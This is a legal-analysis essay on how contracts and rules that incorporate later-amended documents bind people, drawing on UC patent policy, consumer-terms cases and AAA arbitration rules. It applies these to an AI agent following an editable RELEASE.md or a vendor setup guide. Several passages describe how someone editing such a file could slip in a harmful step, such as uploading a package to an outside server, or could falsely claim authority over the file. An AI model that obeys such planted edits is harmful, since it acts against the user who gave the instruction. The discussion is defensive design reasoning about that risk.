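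The University of California's *Patent Policy* (1997) took effect on October 1, 1997, one day before Shaw won his appeal. It rescinded the 1990 scale and put inventions reported before it took effect back under the 50% policy, so Shaw would apparently have earned 50% on his six strawberry varieties even if he had lost. The ruling mattered more for any inventions he reported later, on which the University might otherwise have paid him 35%.

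The ruling also did not cause the University to abandon the scale. According to the May proposal, many faculty members disliked the scale and saw it as a reason not to bother with patents. Returning the earlier inventions to the old policy would also spare the University years of administering three formulas.

The University of California still has two formulas for inventors' shares. According to its *Inventor Share Policy*, inventors hired before April 16, 1990 can choose between the old formula and the 1997 one for everything they report after the change. They choose once, and the old formula applies if they don't reply. The University describes the old percentage as "not subject to change" and the newer one as open to change. The cut-off is the date the 1990 revision took effect, probably because the University added a change clause to its form that year. The University's *Policy on Inventions,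 Patents, and Innovation Transfer* (2024) replaced the 1997 policy but makes its own 35% share "subject to previous versions", and the FAQ on the 2024 policy still describes the choice.

The older version sometimes pays the inventor less. Under the old policy, the University takes 15% of all income for administration before it subtracts expenses. Under the 1997 policy, it subtracts only expenses. In one of the University's examples, an invention with two inventors earns $1,000 and has $600 in expenses. The inventor under the old policy receives $62.50, and the inventor under the 1997 policy receives $70. The old formula pays less in any year when expenses exceed half of income. A fixed reference therefore preserves the terms someone agreed to, even if they turn out to be worse for that person than the newer ones.

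### Authority from assent and authority from office

Two weeks after *Shaw*, UC San Diego's *New UC Patent Policy and Patent Acknowledgement* (1997) told staff why the "agreement" had become an "acknowledgement". According to the notice, recent court decisions had established that the policy "has the force of law" and did not need a formal agreement to be effective. If that is right, the University can change the royalties without anyone's signature.

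Shaw's 50% was binding because both sides had agreed to it. A rule can also bind people who never agreed to it, because whoever made it holds an office with power over them. A city council's parking rules bind drivers in this way. In the 1997 policy, the University claimed this second kind of authority for its president, who was responsible for patent matters and could change any part of the policy.

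A document can be binding both as law and as a term of a contract. In *Kucharczyk v. Regents of University of California* (1996), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, two scientists had invented a method of medical imaging, which the University licensed for a lump sum of $25,000. The scientists received half but thought the University's patent policy obliged it to obtain continuing royalties. Judge Lynch held that the policy had "the force and effect of statute" and was also a term of their contracts, because the forms they signed referred to it. They lost because the requirement they relied on was in a separate summary for companies that sponsored research. One of the scientists had received that summary when he asked for the policy, but Lynch held that it was not part of the policy.

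The kind of authority a text has matters only when the text changes. When the office-holder revises it, the official policy changes, but a copy incorporated into a contract may not, as happened in Shaw's case. The San Diego notice was therefore too broad if it meant that the president could reduce the share owed to people with agreements like his.

The University sometimes acted as if it needed agreement. The 1997 policy left out three groups of unionised employees, who stayed under the 1990 policy until both sides had ratified new collective agreements. The University also asked its staff for new signatures after the Supreme Court patent case *Stanford v. Roche* (2011). The Daily Bruin's *UC clarifies patent ownership rights with amendment* (2012) reported that it had emailed an amendment to 225,000 people to sign electronically by February 29. A University form issued after the 1997 one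 adds "do hereby assign" to the employee's acknowledgment of a duty to assign inventions. The University evidently didn't want to depend on the notice alone, though asking for signatures is not strictly inconsistent with it, because a rule that obliges employees to transfer their patents doesn't necessarily transfer them.

### RELEASE.md on Monday, on Wednesday and at each step

In the RELEASE.md example, suppose the edit came on Tuesday, after the user gave the instruction but before the agent started. If the user pasted Monday's text into the message, the situation is close to Shaw's, because the user has said which words to follow. The agent should not substitute later ones without asking. The pasted text may already have been out of date, as the policy on Shaw's form seems to have been, because a user's own copy of a project is often older than the shared one.

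A user who only named the file hasn't said which version applies. The California default would point to Monday's text, but the reasons for it are weaker here. Shaw gave up patents in return for a 50% share, while the user has given up nothing in return for the steps in RELEASE.md and mostly wants a release that works. Adding "current" wouldn't help much, since the guide that is current on Monday may not be current on Wednesday. The phrase "the applicable University of California Patent Policy" is ambiguous in the same way.

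Using the version from the time of the instruction protects the user best against surprises, because nobody can add an upload to a second server afterward. But the agent has to recover Monday's text, which software can make easy, and it will miss every correction made since then. This works especially badly for a standing instruction such as "always prepare releases following RELEASE.md", which might be a year old by the next release.

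Using the version in force at the start of the task corresponds to the University's disclosure rule. A standing instruction can cover many releases, just as one patent agreement covered a whole career of inventions, so it makes sense to choose the version anew each time. The agent gets Tuesday's correction and then works from a single text to the end. But it also gets any harmful step someone added before Wednesday, and an editor who knows the agent starts at two o'clock every night can make a change five minutes earlier. Inventors who could choose when to report had a similar advantage.

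An agent could instead reread the file before each step. It would pick up urgent corrections, such as a warning that the upload server has just failed, but it might combine parts of two versions that don't fit together. For example, if the agent has already raised the version number, the second step in the guide, and a colleague then moves that step to the end, the agent will reach it again and raise the number twice. An editor who can watch the agent's progress could also wait until the tests have passed before adding something to the file. And if the agent edits RELEASE.md while writing up the changes, it could follow its own words as if they were the user's.

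For most releases, the start of the task is the best of these moments, provided the agent also compares the text with Monday's version. It can accept routine corrections without bothering the user, but it should ask about a new step like the upload, because an instruction given on Monday is poor evidence that the user wanted it. After starting work, the agent should keep to the text it started with and treat later edits as information rather than instructions. A warning that a server has failed, for example, is a good reason to stop, whatever version the agent is following.

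The analysis changes if the person who edited the file has authority of their own. A company might put a release manager in charge of RELEASE.md and require everyone to follow the latest version. The manager's new step would apply because of the manager's position, whether or not the user had agreed to it on Monday. *Shaw* would not help a user who preferred the old text, because the company made the user no promise of terms like the one the University made to Shaw. The agent would need evidence of the manager's position from somewhere other than RELEASE.md, since anyone who can edit the file can add a line claiming to be in charge of it.

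## Changes made after agreement: Douglas v. Talk America and Badie v. Bank of America

When the University of California lowered its royalties, it sent Professor Shaw a form naming the new policy, which he could refuse to sign. Companies with millions of customers seldom ask for signatures when they change their terms. They post the new terms on a website or send them with a bill, and treat continued use of the service as agreement. American courts usually rule against a company that gave no notice of the change, and they may rule against one that did.

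### Four years of using a changed service

Joe Douglas bought long-distance telephone service from America Online (AOL). Talk America later took over that business and posted a revised contract on its website that added service charges, barred customers from suing as a group, sent disputes to arbitration and chose New York law. Douglas said the company never told him about the changes. His credit card payments were automatic, so he had no reason to visit the website to pay a bill. He used the service for four years before he learned of the charges and sued.

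The trial judge ordered Douglas to arbitrate under the posted contract, apparently assuming that he had visited the website to pay. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, cancelled that order in *Douglas v. USDC* (2007), better known as *Douglas v. Talk America*. The court described the case as the first federal appeal about a customer whose only notice of new terms was a posting on the company's website.

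The court treated the revised contract as an offer. One party cannot change a contract alone, and a person generally cannot accept an offer without knowing it exists. Douglas's four years of using the service therefore didn't show that he had agreed to the changes. Even if use could count as assent, it would count only after "proper notice of the proposed changes".

The judges explained in a footnote that, without notice, Douglas could not have known when to check the posted contract, so he would have had to check it every day. He would also have had to "compare every word" of it with his own contract to find any changes.

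The law firm Fenwick pointed out a month after the decision that neither court had seen the original contract. Douglas might have agreed at the start that AOL could change the terms by posting new ones. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Contract Amendment Without Notice*, assumed that the contract did contain such a clause and that the judges rejected the change anyway. That is possible, but the judges never mentioned such a clause, and they probably would have discussed one if they had meant to override it. The safer reading is that the decision covers only contracts with no clause about changes, which posting alone doesn't change.

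Goldman disliked these clauses in any case. He thought it impractical to make customers check back for changes, and he expected courts to limit what a company could change this way even if they accepted the method.

### Notice by mail and a clause allowing changes

Bank of America lost even though it had a clause allowing changes and notified its customers by mail. From June 1992 it enclosed a half-page leaflet with its monthly statements, announcing that either the customer or the bank could have an arbitrator or a court-appointed referee decide any dispute between them. The credit card agreement let the bank change "any term, condition, service or feature" of an account "at any time", with whatever notice the law required. According to the leaflet, the new provision would cover "all past and future transactions" of customers who kept using their accounts.

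Four cardholders sued. After a 17-day trial, the judge upheld the new clause and found that all four had read it. In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), Presiding Justice Phelan reversed that decision.

The bank argued that its customers had consented in advance to any term it might add, as long as it followed the agreed procedure, which required only notice. Phelan thought the court first had to work out what customers understood by "terms" when they agreed that the bank could change them. The original agreements dealt with interest rates, fees, credit limits, payments, lost cards and mistakes on bills. They didn't cover how or where to resolve a legal dispute. A customer reading them would have had no idea that the bank might one day use the change clause to take away the right to a jury trial.

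Other evidence supported this narrow reading. Two older versions of the clause had let the bank "add new terms", but the bank later dropped those words. An application form said "all terms are subject to change", and one of the bank's marketing managers testified that this referred to rates, fees and similar charges. Phelan resolved any remaining doubt against the bank because it had written the form and customers could only accept or reject it.

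Two older bank cases that Phelan discussed show how the subject of a change matters. In *Krupp v. Franklin Savings Bank* (1938), a depositor had agreed to follow the bank's bylaws and any amendments. Depositors had to present their passbooks to withdraw money, and twelve years later the bank began requiring a bond from anyone replacing a lost one. A New York court upheld the change, which Phelan thought was clearly related to the original passbook rule. In the other case, from 1924, a San Francisco savings bank that could amend its bylaws without notice or consent stopped paying interest on accounts that had been dormant for ten years. The court refused to enforce that amendment without the depositors' consent, although the agreement had dealt with interest from the start. A change on a subject the agreement already covers can therefore still take away too much of what the customer was promised.

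Phelan also relied on good faith. When a contract gives one party discretion over the other's rights, that party must use the discretion reasonably, whatever its motive. The bank could have asked for arbitration when customers opened their accounts but did not, and Phelan held that it could not later use its power to change the terms to "recapture" the opportunity. The bank could still change fees, grace periods and interest rates, subject to the same duty. The California Supreme Court had already let another bank vary its charge for bounced cheques, because customers had agreed to "present and future" charges.

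The leaflet was also not very honest. Its phrase "If you or we request" made arbitration sound optional, but a customer could not refuse if the bank requested it. Phelan concluded that the bank had worded the leaflet to make customers less likely to notice the change and object. Under California law, a person gives up a jury trial only by agreeing to do so in clear terms, and continuing to use a credit card after receiving this leaflet didn't meet that standard.

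Courts in other states are more favorable to companies. In *Canteen v. Charlotte Metro Credit Union* (2024), the North Carolina Supreme Court upheld an arbitration clause that a credit union had added under a change clause. According to Ellis & Winters' *North Carolina Supreme Court Affirms Enforceability of Arbitration Clause Added by Amendment*, the ruling applies at least where the original agreement already included some way of choosing a court or resolving disputes.

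It may therefore be compatible with Phelan's test, depending on how broadly one describes the original subject. An arbitration clause only revises that subject if it was "resolving disputes", but introduces a new one if it was "which court to use". Campbell (2026), in *Pocket Arbitration!*, prefers the narrower description because a clause choosing a court preserves the right to a jury trial, whereas arbitration removes it. This is the better approach, since almost any two terms have the same subject if the description is broad enough. Campbell also argues that applying the new clause to claims that already existed should have counted as a breach of the duty of good faith.

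### Promises that one side can rewrite

Suppose an employer and an employee both promise to arbitrate their disputes, but the employer may cancel the agreement at any time, even after a claim begins. Only the employee has given up the right to go to court, because the employer can withdraw whenever arbitration looks unfavourable. Lawyers call the employer's promise illusory, meaning that it is worded as a promise but doesn't commit the employer to anything.

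Phelan worried that an unlimited power to change the credit card agreements would make them illusory too, so he limited the power to the "universe of terms" in the original agreements. Texas courts look for limits in the wording of the contract itself and will not enforce the promise if they find none.

In November 1997 Halliburton told its employees that anyone who worked after January 1, 1998 would be agreeing to arbitrate employment disputes. James Myers, who had worked for one of its companies for about thirty years, looked briefly at the papers and kept working. The company later demoted him from welding foreman, and he sued for discrimination. The Texas Supreme Court held in *In re Halliburton Company* (2002) that Myers had accepted the change by continuing to work after receiving notice. Chief Justice Phillips wrote that an employer that could dismiss him at any time could also offer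 him new take-it-or-leave-it terms.

Halliburton had kept the right to amend or end the arbitration programme, but its promise was not illusory. No amendment would apply to a dispute Halliburton already knew about. It could end the programme only after ten days' notice, and disputes that had arisen before then would still go to arbitration.

The employee handbook at 24 Hour Fitness had no such limits. John Carey, a sales representative, signed a form accepting the handbook's arbitration clause and the company's right to "revise, delete, and add to" the handbook. He later sued for unpaid overtime, and the company asked for arbitration. In *Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness, USA, Incorporated*, Judge Prado (2012) held for the Fifth Circuit that the clause was illusory because the company had the power to change it, whether or not it had done so.

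The company replied that it had promised written notice of any change, which employees could then accept by staying or reject by leaving. Prado agreed that a change required notice and acceptance, but neither requirement prevented the company from applying a new rule to a claim an employee had already brought. Ten days' notice would not help someone whose case was already under way. The handbook did not address past disputes, and Prado followed earlier decisions that had read such silence as allowing retroactive changes.

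In one of those decisions, *Morrison v. Amway Corp.* (2008), Amway's distributors had to follow its rules as "amended and published from time to time" in the company's literature. The court found the arbitration clause in those rules illusory because Amway could have published a change and applied it to a dispute that had already begun. An "as amended" clause is therefore more likely to be enforceable in Texas if amendments apply only to later events.

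Phelan's solution seems more sensible than Prado's for most purposes. Phelan removed the excessive part of the power and kept the rest of the agreement, while Prado discarded a promise because of something the company might have done. Prado's rule gives companies a strong reason to write the limits down, though it is a rule of Texas law, and he acknowledged that notice may be enough in Louisiana.

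### The law in 2026

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements. One of these, *Consumer Contracts*, includes a section on changing standard terms. Arizona's highest court adopted a 2022 draft of that section in a case about a credit union.

Under the draft, a business must give customers reasonable notice of the new term and a reasonable chance to review it. It must also let them reject the term and continue under the old one, and warn them that continuing without rejecting it counts as acceptance. Customers who neither agree nor object accept the change if they keep taking the contract's benefits after the deadline to reject it.

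In the Arizona case, *Cornell v. Desert Financial Credit Union*, Eva Cornell twice saw a "Change-in-Terms" banner on her account statement but never clicked the link below it. She could have opted out of the new arbitration clause and kept her account. Justice Lopez (2023) held that a business can change its terms in this way if the original terms warned customers that changes were possible, even if customers have no actual knowledge of the new term.

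The most valuable part of the draft is the right to refuse the new term and keep the old one. Myers could refuse Halliburton's new term only by giving up his job. The draft still lets a business reserve the right to end its relationship with customers who refuse, unless ending it would impose an unreasonable cost or burden. In mass-market deals, Virginia Code § 59.1-503.4 requires only that customers be free to leave if they cannot accept a change to a material term.

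Two Ninth Circuit rulings from 2026, neither of which is precedent, show that the law of notice is still unsettled. In *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile, Inc.*, Tile, which makes a tracking device, had emailed its users a link to new terms, with a warning that using its app after a stated date would count as agreement. One user found the email in her spam folder months later, and another never saw it. Both opened the app after the date, and the judges held that both had agreed. The email didn't have to mention every revision. But the judges thought Tile should have done more, such as showing a message inside the app, and they declined to approve mass emails in every case.

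Five months later, the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Rickes v. Thermo Fisher Scientific, Inc.* (2026). The employer had sent Scott Rickes four emails about an arbitration agreement, but its records did not show that he had opened any of them. He kept working and did not opt out within 45 days, but the court held that this was not assent.

These rulings are hard to reconcile, because one of the Tile users had not seen her email either. The best distinction is probably that the Tile users took a specific step that the email had described as agreement, whereas Rickes only carried on with his job. The Tile users had also accepted earlier versions of the terms. Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email*, criticises the judges for not asking whether those earlier terms allowed changes by email, which would affect what a reasonable user expected. The earlier terms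 did require users to "expressly agree" to material changes in the arbitration section, and the judges stretched the word "expressly" a long way by treating opening the app as express agreement.

A Colorado case concerned new terms that Photobucket, a photo storage service, introduced in 2024. Goldman's *Photobucket’s Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails* reports that the terms included consent to derive biometric information, such as facial measurements, from users' photos for AI purposes. According to Olshan's *Colorado Federal Court Allows Privacy and AI Training Claims to Proceed*, leaving an old account open was not the "continued use" that would bind someone to these terms. One user did have to arbitrate because, according to Bloomberg Law's *Photobucket Can Arbitrate Some Claims in Biometric-Privacy Suit* (2026), the terms in effect when she joined had given her notice that the company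 could impose new ones.

Courts are also wary of changes that companies make after being sued. Mealey's *9th Circuit* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce an employer's new arbitration agreement that would have removed employees from a pending group lawsuit unless they opted out of the agreement or quit.

Even a well-designed notice may not inform anyone. McCoy (2025) agrees with the Restatement's drafters that disclosures to consumers do not work. A conspicuous notice can also help a company defend a harsh term that its customers never understood. Weise (2025), in *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts*, points out that the Restatement recognises this problem and adds other protections against unfair terms.

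### Which reasons for notice survive cheap comparison

An AI agent can easily do the checking that nobody could have expected of Douglas. Software projects usually keep every saved version of a file, and standard tools can list each line that differs between two versions. It is reasonable to expect an agent to compare versions before every release.

The footnote's argument about labour therefore has little force for an agent, and Goldman's practical objection to telling people to check back for changes mostly disappears too. If a user writes "follow RELEASE.md as it stands when you start", the agent can check the current version in moments.

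But the main argument in *Douglas* did not depend on the work of finding changes. The revised contract was an offer, and Douglas had not accepted it. Even if he had owned a program that found all four changes overnight, Talk America would still have needed his agreement. In *Badie*, the four cardholders had read the new clause, but it still failed.

An agent should therefore treat detecting a change and accepting it as separate tasks. It can detect changes on its own, but it can accept one only as far as the user's instruction allows, because the agent's reading of the file doesn't give the user notice.

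Comparing versions of a file also won't detect every change that matters. An instruction's effect can change while its wording stays the same. If RELEASE.md still tells the agent to run "make build" but somebody has altered the script behind that command, the comparison will show no change. It also can't establish what the user knew. If the user last read the guide in March, comparing Monday's text with Wednesday's leaves out several months of earlier edits that the user may not know about.

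Reporting a change still takes the user's time and attention. An agent that reported every corrected spelling would soon produce the kind of notice McCoy describes, which people receive and ignore, so it has to decide which changes to ask the user about.

### Updating a command and adding a new kind of action

Suppose RELEASE.md received two edits on Tuesday. One replaced the test command because the project had switched testing tools. The other added the upload to a second server.

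The new test command is like a change in a credit card fee. Monday's guide already told the agent to run the tests, and the edit serves the same purpose, so the agent can use the new command and mention it in its report.

The upload resembles the bank's arbitration clause, which is another reason for the agent to ask first. None of the steps in Monday's guide sent the package anywhere, so a user who accepted them had no particular reason to expect an upload.

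The agent will do better to compare consequences, as Campbell does with arbitration and a choice of court. The upload gives the package to someone who would not otherwise have received it, and the user may be unable to get it back. An editor might object, as in the disagreement over *Canteen*, that a release guide is about publishing software, which means sending it somewhere. But "publishing" is broad enough to cover almost any upload.

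An agent that looks only for new kinds of action would miss some dangerous edits. If Monday's guide had already included an upload to the project's own server, an editor could send the package to a stranger just by changing the address. The edit would only update a command, much as the San Francisco bank only changed its rules on interest. The agent should ask about that edit too. But it doesn't need to ask about some added steps. A second round of tests supports something the guide already required, as the bond for lost passbooks did.

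When the agent does ask, it should name the server, explain that the step is new and ask whether to carry it out. A notice in the bank's style, such as "RELEASE.md has changed, continuing with the latest version", would be accurate but would tell the user almost nothing.

Under the Restatement draft, a customer who rejects a new term keeps the old one. This suggests that the agent can run the tests and build the package, but leave out the upload until the user replies. It shouldn't treat silence as agreement, the way Rickes's employer did, especially if the user may not have seen the question.

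A user can permit changes in advance. The instruction "Follow RELEASE.md, including any later edits" works like a change clause and makes clear that the agent should accept routine edits. On Phelan's reasoning, it would still not cover a step unrelated to anything in the guide. The limits in *Halliburton* also support not applying later edits to a release already in progress.

The rule against illusory promises is less relevant to the instruction itself, because the user is not exchanging promises with the editor and may want the agent to do whatever a trusted colleague writes. But Prado's concern does apply to safeguards in the file. If RELEASE.md says "ask before uploading anything", an editor can delete that line and add an upload in the same edit. A user who wants to rely on such a limit should put it in the instruction to the agent, or in another file that the guide's editors cannot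 change.

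## Rules kept by an outside body: arbitration clauses that adopt rules as amended

Bank of America and Halliburton changed terms they had written themselves. Many contracts instead adopt rules written by an organisation that isn't a party to the contract, and American courts accept later changes to those rules much more readily. The best-known examples are the rules of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit organisation that administers arbitrations.

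### One sentence that adopts sixty rules

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) publishes a model clause for businesses to copy into their contracts, requiring any dispute about the contract to go to arbitration administered by the AAA "under its Commercial Arbitration Rules". Parties who use the clause adopt sixty numbered rules on matters such as filing a claim, choosing arbitrators and holding hearings. The promise to arbitrate is in the contract itself, which avoids the problems that arise when one contract incorporates an arbitration clause from another.

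The sentence doesn't give a date or mention amendments, but the rules do both. The American Arbitration Association's (AAA) *Commercial Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures* took effect on September 1, 2022. Under Rule R-1(a), the rules and any amendments apply "in the form in effect" when the claimant meets the AAA's administrative requirements, mainly a written demand, the filing fee and a copy of the arbitration agreement. If two companies signed a contract in 2019 and one filed a claim in 2023, the 2022 edition would govern.

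The University of California's royalty rule worked in much the same way. The reference follows amendments until someone files a claim, and is then fixed for that claim. According to the National Law Review's *AAA Amendments to The Commercial Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures* (2022), the 2022 changes did not affect arbitrations that had already begun unless the parties agreed otherwise. That removes Judge Prado's worry about new rules for a claim already under way. It protects people less than Halliburton's programme did, because the new rules still apply to a dispute that both sides know about if nobody has filed a claim.

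Oddly, a reader has to open the rules to find out which edition applies. If a judge read the 2019 contract as a fixed reference to that year's edition, the 2022 rules would still apply, because the 2019 edition also required the version in force at filing. A fixed reference stays fixed only if the adopted document doesn't itself point to later versions.

Parties who want an old edition therefore have to ask for it. Goodwin's *ICC Arbitration Rules Effective June 1, 2026* (2026) explains that the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which administers many cross-border arbitrations, applies its new rules to cases begun on or after that date unless the parties agreed to an earlier edition. But Bradley's *Notable Changes to the ICC Arbitration Rules* (2026) reports that the ICC's fast-track procedure now covers disputes of up to $4 million by default only under arbitration agreements that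 took effect on or after June 1. This is a sensible compromise, since companies that signed earlier may have relied on getting the full procedure for a dispute of that size.

Adopted rules can change quickly. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), under which an AI system makes a preliminary decision, took effect in November 2025. A new edition, *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), replaced them about three and a half months later, on February 18, 2026. Both editions apply the version in effect when someone files the case, so a person who agreed to the rules in December and filed in March would have been subject to a version that didn't exist when they agreed.

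### Why courts trust the AAA with the text

Courts seem to accept this arrangement largely without question, probably in part because anyone can read the rules. The AAA's *AAA Commercial Arbitration Rules, Forms & Fee Schedule* page offers the current edition for download and links to an archive of older ones. Douglas, by contrast, would have had to keep checking his telephone company's website for changes he had no reason to expect.

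The rules also deal mostly with procedure. *The 2022 AAA Commercial Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures Significant Amendments* (American Arbitration Association, 2022) lists changes such as video hearings and an increase in the claim limit for the fast-track procedure from $75,000 to $100,000. None of the listed changes alters the price of the goods or the quality the seller promised. But procedure can affect who wins. Under the AAA's *Consumer Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures* (2025), in force since May 1, 2025, the arbitrator normally decides claims of $25,000 or less from documents alone. That could hurt a customer whose case depends on convincing the arbitrator in person.

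The best reason to trust the AAA is that neither party writes its rules. The University of California saved money by cutting Shaw's royalties, but the AAA has no stake in who wins a particular dispute. It also sought public comment on its 2025 changes, according to the AAA's *AAA Updates Consumer and Employment Arbitration Rules* (2025). It had proposed doubling the $25,000 limit for documents-only cases, but the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *AAA Unveils Significant Revisions to Consumer Arbitration Rules* (2025) reports that the AAA dropped the idea after the comments.

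The AAA has some reason to please businesses, though, even if it tries to be fair. Businesses usually write the arbitration clauses in consumer contracts, so they decide whether the AAA gets the work. The Class Defense Blog's *American Arbitration Association Announces New Consumer and Employment Arbitration Rules* (2025), which takes the companies' side, welcomed the AAA's adoption of some of the blog's suggestions, then advised businesses to consider whether to name the AAA at all. However, the AAA can refuse cases under consumer clauses that fail its fairness standards.

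### A document that extends its own powers

An adopted document can also contain rules about when it applies. The AAA's consumer rules apply to consumer contracts even if the contract names a different set of AAA rules. NCLC's *Using AAA's Rules to Defeat Arbitration Requirements* points out that this helps consumers, who get rights that the commercial rules don't offer. It is also fairly harmless to the business, which chose the AAA and can expect it to know which of its rules suit the case.

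The rule on jurisdiction is much harder to justify. Courts normally decide whether a dispute belongs in arbitration. In *First Options of Chicago v. Kaplan* (1995), the US Supreme Court let parties give that decision to the arbitrator only if there was "clear and unmistakable" evidence that they had agreed to it. In 1998 the AAA adopted a rule giving arbitrators the power to rule on their own jurisdiction. Sources from the time described the rule as a response to *First Options*, although at least one scholar reads the history differently. If those sources are right, the AAA wrote the rule to provide evidence of agreement in contracts to which it was not a party.

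Judge Thapar considered that rule in the Sixth Circuit's *Blanton v. Domino's Pizza Franchising LLC* (2020). Derek Piersing worked at a Domino's franchise and took a second job at another in 2018. The second franchise had him sign an agreement to arbitrate employment issues under the "then-current" AAA rules. The first franchise then fired him. He believed this was because Domino's did not let its franchises hire each other's workers without permission, and he sued Domino's under antitrust law. Domino's asked for arbitration, although it had not signed his agreement.

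Thapar decided only that an arbitrator should determine whether Domino's could use an agreement it hadn't signed. The agreement expressly adopted the AAA rules and linked to the AAA's website, and the rules gave the arbitrator power to decide jurisdiction. By his count, eleven of the twelve other federal appeal courts had accepted such a reference as clear and unmistakable evidence that the parties had agreed to give the arbitrator that power.

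Piersing argued that the AAA rules applied only to claims covered by his agreement, so a court first had to decide whether his claims were covered. Thapar answered that this would leave the jurisdiction rule with no effect. Piersing also pointed out that the rule did not make the arbitrators' power exclusive. Thapar compared the rule to a parent telling one child that she can have the car tonight, which the other children would understand to mean that they can't.

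Thapar accepted, however, that if Piersing had never signed anything, a court would have to decide whether an agreement existed, whatever the AAA rules provided. The rules can therefore extend the arbitrator's powers under an agreement, but they can't prove that someone made the agreement.

Florida's courts disagreed about whether a consumer contract that adopts the AAA rules lets an arbitrator decide if a dispute is subject to arbitration. A couple sued Airbnb, alleging that the owner of a condominium they had rented through its website had secretly recorded them. They had clicked a button to accept Airbnb's terms, which adopted the AAA rules. Mondaq's *Who Decides If a Dispute Is Subject to Arbitration* reports that an appeal court held, two to one, that neither the clause nor the AAA rule was clear enough to take that decision away from a judge.

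The Florida Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Airbnb, Inc. v. John Doe* (2022), in an opinion by Justice Polston. Faegre Drinker's *Florida Supreme Court Upholds Airbnb Clickwrap Arbitration Clause* lists three reasons: Airbnb's terms expressly incorporated the rules, the terms provided a link and the AAA's phone number, and the rules expressly let the arbitrator decide. The reference was much better than the one in *Affinity*, where the company couldn't give a consistent address for its terms.

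Justice Labarga, the only dissenter, thought that adopting hundreds of pages of rules made the relevant provision very hard for consumers to find, according to RumbergerKirk's *Florida High Court Says Airbnb Arbitration Sticks*. Both courts refused to treat consumers or ordinary workers differently from businesses. Thapar found no such distinction in the federal arbitration statute and added that Piersing had certified that he had time to consult a lawyer.

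Labarga has the better argument about consumers. A link and a clear title are enough for ordinary incorporation, but *First Options* requires stronger evidence on this point. That higher standard seems to add little if a rule inside an unread document satisfies it. Reed Smith's *Florida Supreme Court Checks Out of Airbnb* (2022) notes that a Restatement on international arbitration also rejects the majority view. The majority view makes more sense for companies, whose lawyers have known for years how courts read these clauses. Thapar thought changing that reading now would deprive many parties of what they bargained for.

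The problem is worse when a clause adopts the rules as amended. Someone who signed such a clause for the AAA rules in 1996 and filed a claim in 1999 would have come under a jurisdiction rule that didn't exist when they signed. Thapar didn't have to consider such a case, because Piersing signed twenty years after the rule appeared, and Thapar stressed how the parties would have understood it in 2018. On that reasoning, the person who signed in 1996 shouldn't lose the right to have a judge decide jurisdiction, since nobody at the time could have understood the rules to take that right away.

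The AAA has also strengthened the rule since 1998. Its 2022 commercial rules let arbitrators decide jurisdiction "without any need to refer such matters first to a court". The 2013 edition lacked those words, and the AAA's list of significant amendments doesn't mention the addition. Someone who relied on the list would have missed a change that helps answer Piersing's argument about exclusive power.

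### When the named body stops acting

The National Arbitration Forum used to decide large numbers of consumer disputes, many of them about credit card debts. In July 2009 Minnesota's attorney general sued it, alleging that it had hidden its financial ties to the debt-collection industry. If that was true, the Forum was hardly neutral, even though it was not a party to the contracts that named it. Within days it settled by agreeing to stop taking consumer cases. Many contracts still required arbitration by the Forum, and courts had to decide what to do with them.

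Federal law lets a court appoint a replacement when there is a "lapse" in naming an arbitrator. Many courts would appoint one only if the choice of the Forum was incidental to the agreement to arbitrate. If the choice was integral, they refused to enforce the agreement.

In *Khan v. Dell* (2012), a customer sued over an allegedly defective computer. Dell's terms required him to resolve disputes "exclusively" by arbitration administered by the Forum. The Third Circuit thought this could mean either that disputes had to be arbitrated or that only the Forum could arbitrate them. Because federal policy favours arbitration, a divided court adopted the first reading and allowed a substitute for the Forum. The Fifth Circuit had reached the opposite result in *Ranzy v. Tijerina* (2010), where a loan agreement called for arbitration by the Forum under the Forum's own code. It refused to appoint a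 substitute because it held that the choice of the Forum was integral to the arbitration agreement.

Both courts were looking for a preference that the customers probably never had, since the company usually chose the Forum. *Ranzy* seems fairer because the company that drafted the clause could easily have named a second choice.

The AAA's consumer rules let the parties go to court if the AAA refuses a case, for example because a party hasn't paid its fees. But that rule doesn't cover what happens if the AAA closes, so a careful drafter would put an alternative in the contract.

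### Why federal agencies must name an edition

Federal agencies cannot adopt private standards the way companies adopt the AAA rules. When an agency names an outside publication in a regulation, 1 CFR 51.1 limits the reference to the approved edition. If the publisher amends the publication or issues a new edition, the approved edition remains the law until the agency changes its regulation.

A moving reference would let the publisher change the law by revising its own document, without requiring the agency to consider the change or give the public its usual chance to comment. A factory owner who must follow a safety standard has not agreed to it, unlike a company that signs a clause adopting the AAA's rules.

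In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. It called this private lawmaking "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", partly because the rule-makers' interests could be opposed to those of the people bound by the rules.

A drawback of the fixed-edition rule is that agencies often take a long time to update their references. A federal workplace rule on overhead cranes adopted a 1967 standard and was still citing it decades later. The delay is worth accepting when the standard binds people who didn't choose it, but it would be harder to justify for two companies that are content to let the AAA update its own rules.

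### Following a vendor's current guide

Suppose a shop owner gives an agent the web address of a payment company's setup guide and tells it to connect the shop's website to the company, "following its current setup guide". Under the American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s filing rule, the agent would use the version that is online when it starts work. It should also save a dated copy so that the owner can check later what it followed. Court libraries have saved dated copies of the AAA's rules. The Seventh Circuit library's copy of the *Commercial Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures* (2013), for example, gives May 31, 2016, as the date the page was visited.

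The payment company's staff can change the guide, and so can any contractor who runs its website or anyone who breaks into the site. The owner doesn't control these people and probably can't see what they changed. Unlike the files in a software project, many web pages have no public history, so the agent may have no earlier version to compare the guide with.

The payment company also deserves less trust than the AAA. Its guide is public, and most of the steps are probably routine, but the company profits if its customers buy more services or share more data. The agent can follow the technical steps without asking the owner, but it should check before choosing a paid plan or sharing customer records that the connection doesn't need.

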